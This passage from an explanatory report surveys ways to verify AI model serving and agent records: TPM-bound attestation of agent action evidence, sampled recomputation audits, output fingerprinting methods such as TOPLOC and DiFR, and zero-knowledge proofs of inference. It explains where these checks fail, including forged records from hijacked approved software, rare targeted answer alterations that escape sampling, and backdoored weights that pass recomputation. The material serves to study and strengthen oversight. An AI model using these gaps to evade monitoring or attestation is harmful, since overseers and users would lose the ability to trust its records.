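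Other work focuses on keeping a record for later review. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starts from action evidence packages, which are signed records of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. The agent's own software writes these records, so a modified server could produce a perfectly signed account of something that never happened. Sokolov proposes tying each record to the state of the machine:

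```
bound value = H( outcome ‖ verifier's random number )
```

A TPM signs this value together with registers that identify the software and the model. In Sokolov's experiment, the verifier rejected a forged outcome, an old signature and a machine with a different model measurement. But Sokolov used an emulated TPM, an invented agent record and an arbitrary value in place of a model's hash. The experiment shows that the protocol works, but nobody has yet tested it with a real agent on protected hardware.

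Even then, the TPM would sign whatever outcome the software gave it. An intruder who took over the approved software without changing the registers could get a genuine signature on a false record.

### Checking the answer instead of the machine

A user who wants to know whether the advertised model wrote an answer can have someone else run the same model on the same prompt and compare the results. The user may then not need evidence about the machine.

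Checking every answer this way would roughly double the computing cost, so an auditor would check a random sample. The operator has to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor will pick. If a fraction *f* of the answers came from the wrong model and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

Sampling is good at detecting an operator that cuts costs but poor at detecting a targeted attack. A sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of detecting an operator that secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of answers. If the operator instead alters one answer in a million to harm a particular user, the chance falls to 0.03%.

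Machines running the same software without tampering can also produce different outputs. Sokolov points out that repeating a randomly sampled answer requires the same settings, the same random number generator state and the same order of arithmetic. In 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely word, and got 80 different answers. The server had grouped requests differently each time, which changed the rounding. Special GPU kernels made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a speed test they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

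An auditor can instead allow for small differences. TOPLOC, a method published in January 2025, has the server save a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The auditor processes the finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating it word by word, and checks whether the values it gets are close enough to the fingerprints. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. DiFR, from November 2025, needs no fingerprints if the server and the auditor use the same random seed. It could reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from about 300 tokens of output.

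A cryptographic proof lets a user check an answer without repeating the computation. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. The operator then turns the model's arithmetic into a huge system of equations and produces a short proof that the committed weights and the prompt lead to this answer. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Producing the proof is slow. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof of under 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. ZKTorch, a more general tool from 2025, needed roughly 20 minutes for a model with 6 billion. A service could send the answer at once and the proof later, but at these speeds it couldn't practically produce a proof for every chat message. Such systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so an operator has to serve that version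 of the model for the proof to apply exactly.

| Claim | Recomputing a sample | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| The stated model produced this answer | Only if this answer is in the sample, and allowing for rounding | Yes |
| The operator doesn't routinely substitute a cheaper model | Yes, with high probability | Yes, if every answer has a proof |
| The server kept no copy of the question | No | No |
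| The answer is correct and harmless | No | No |

Copying a conversation to a disk doesn't change the model's answer, so neither method can detect it. A backdoored model also passes, because the auditor's copy of the weights contains the same backdoor and gives the same harmful answer.

Recomputation can reduce the user's privacy, because the auditor needs the user's prompt. The auditor could use invented prompts instead, as long as the operator can't tell them from real ones. Or the auditor could run its copy of the model in another attested confidential VM, but then the user again depends on what a launch digest can prove.

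Operators with the most to hide may also be able to defeat these checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Commercial products already contained the technology needed for fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable, state-backed operator.
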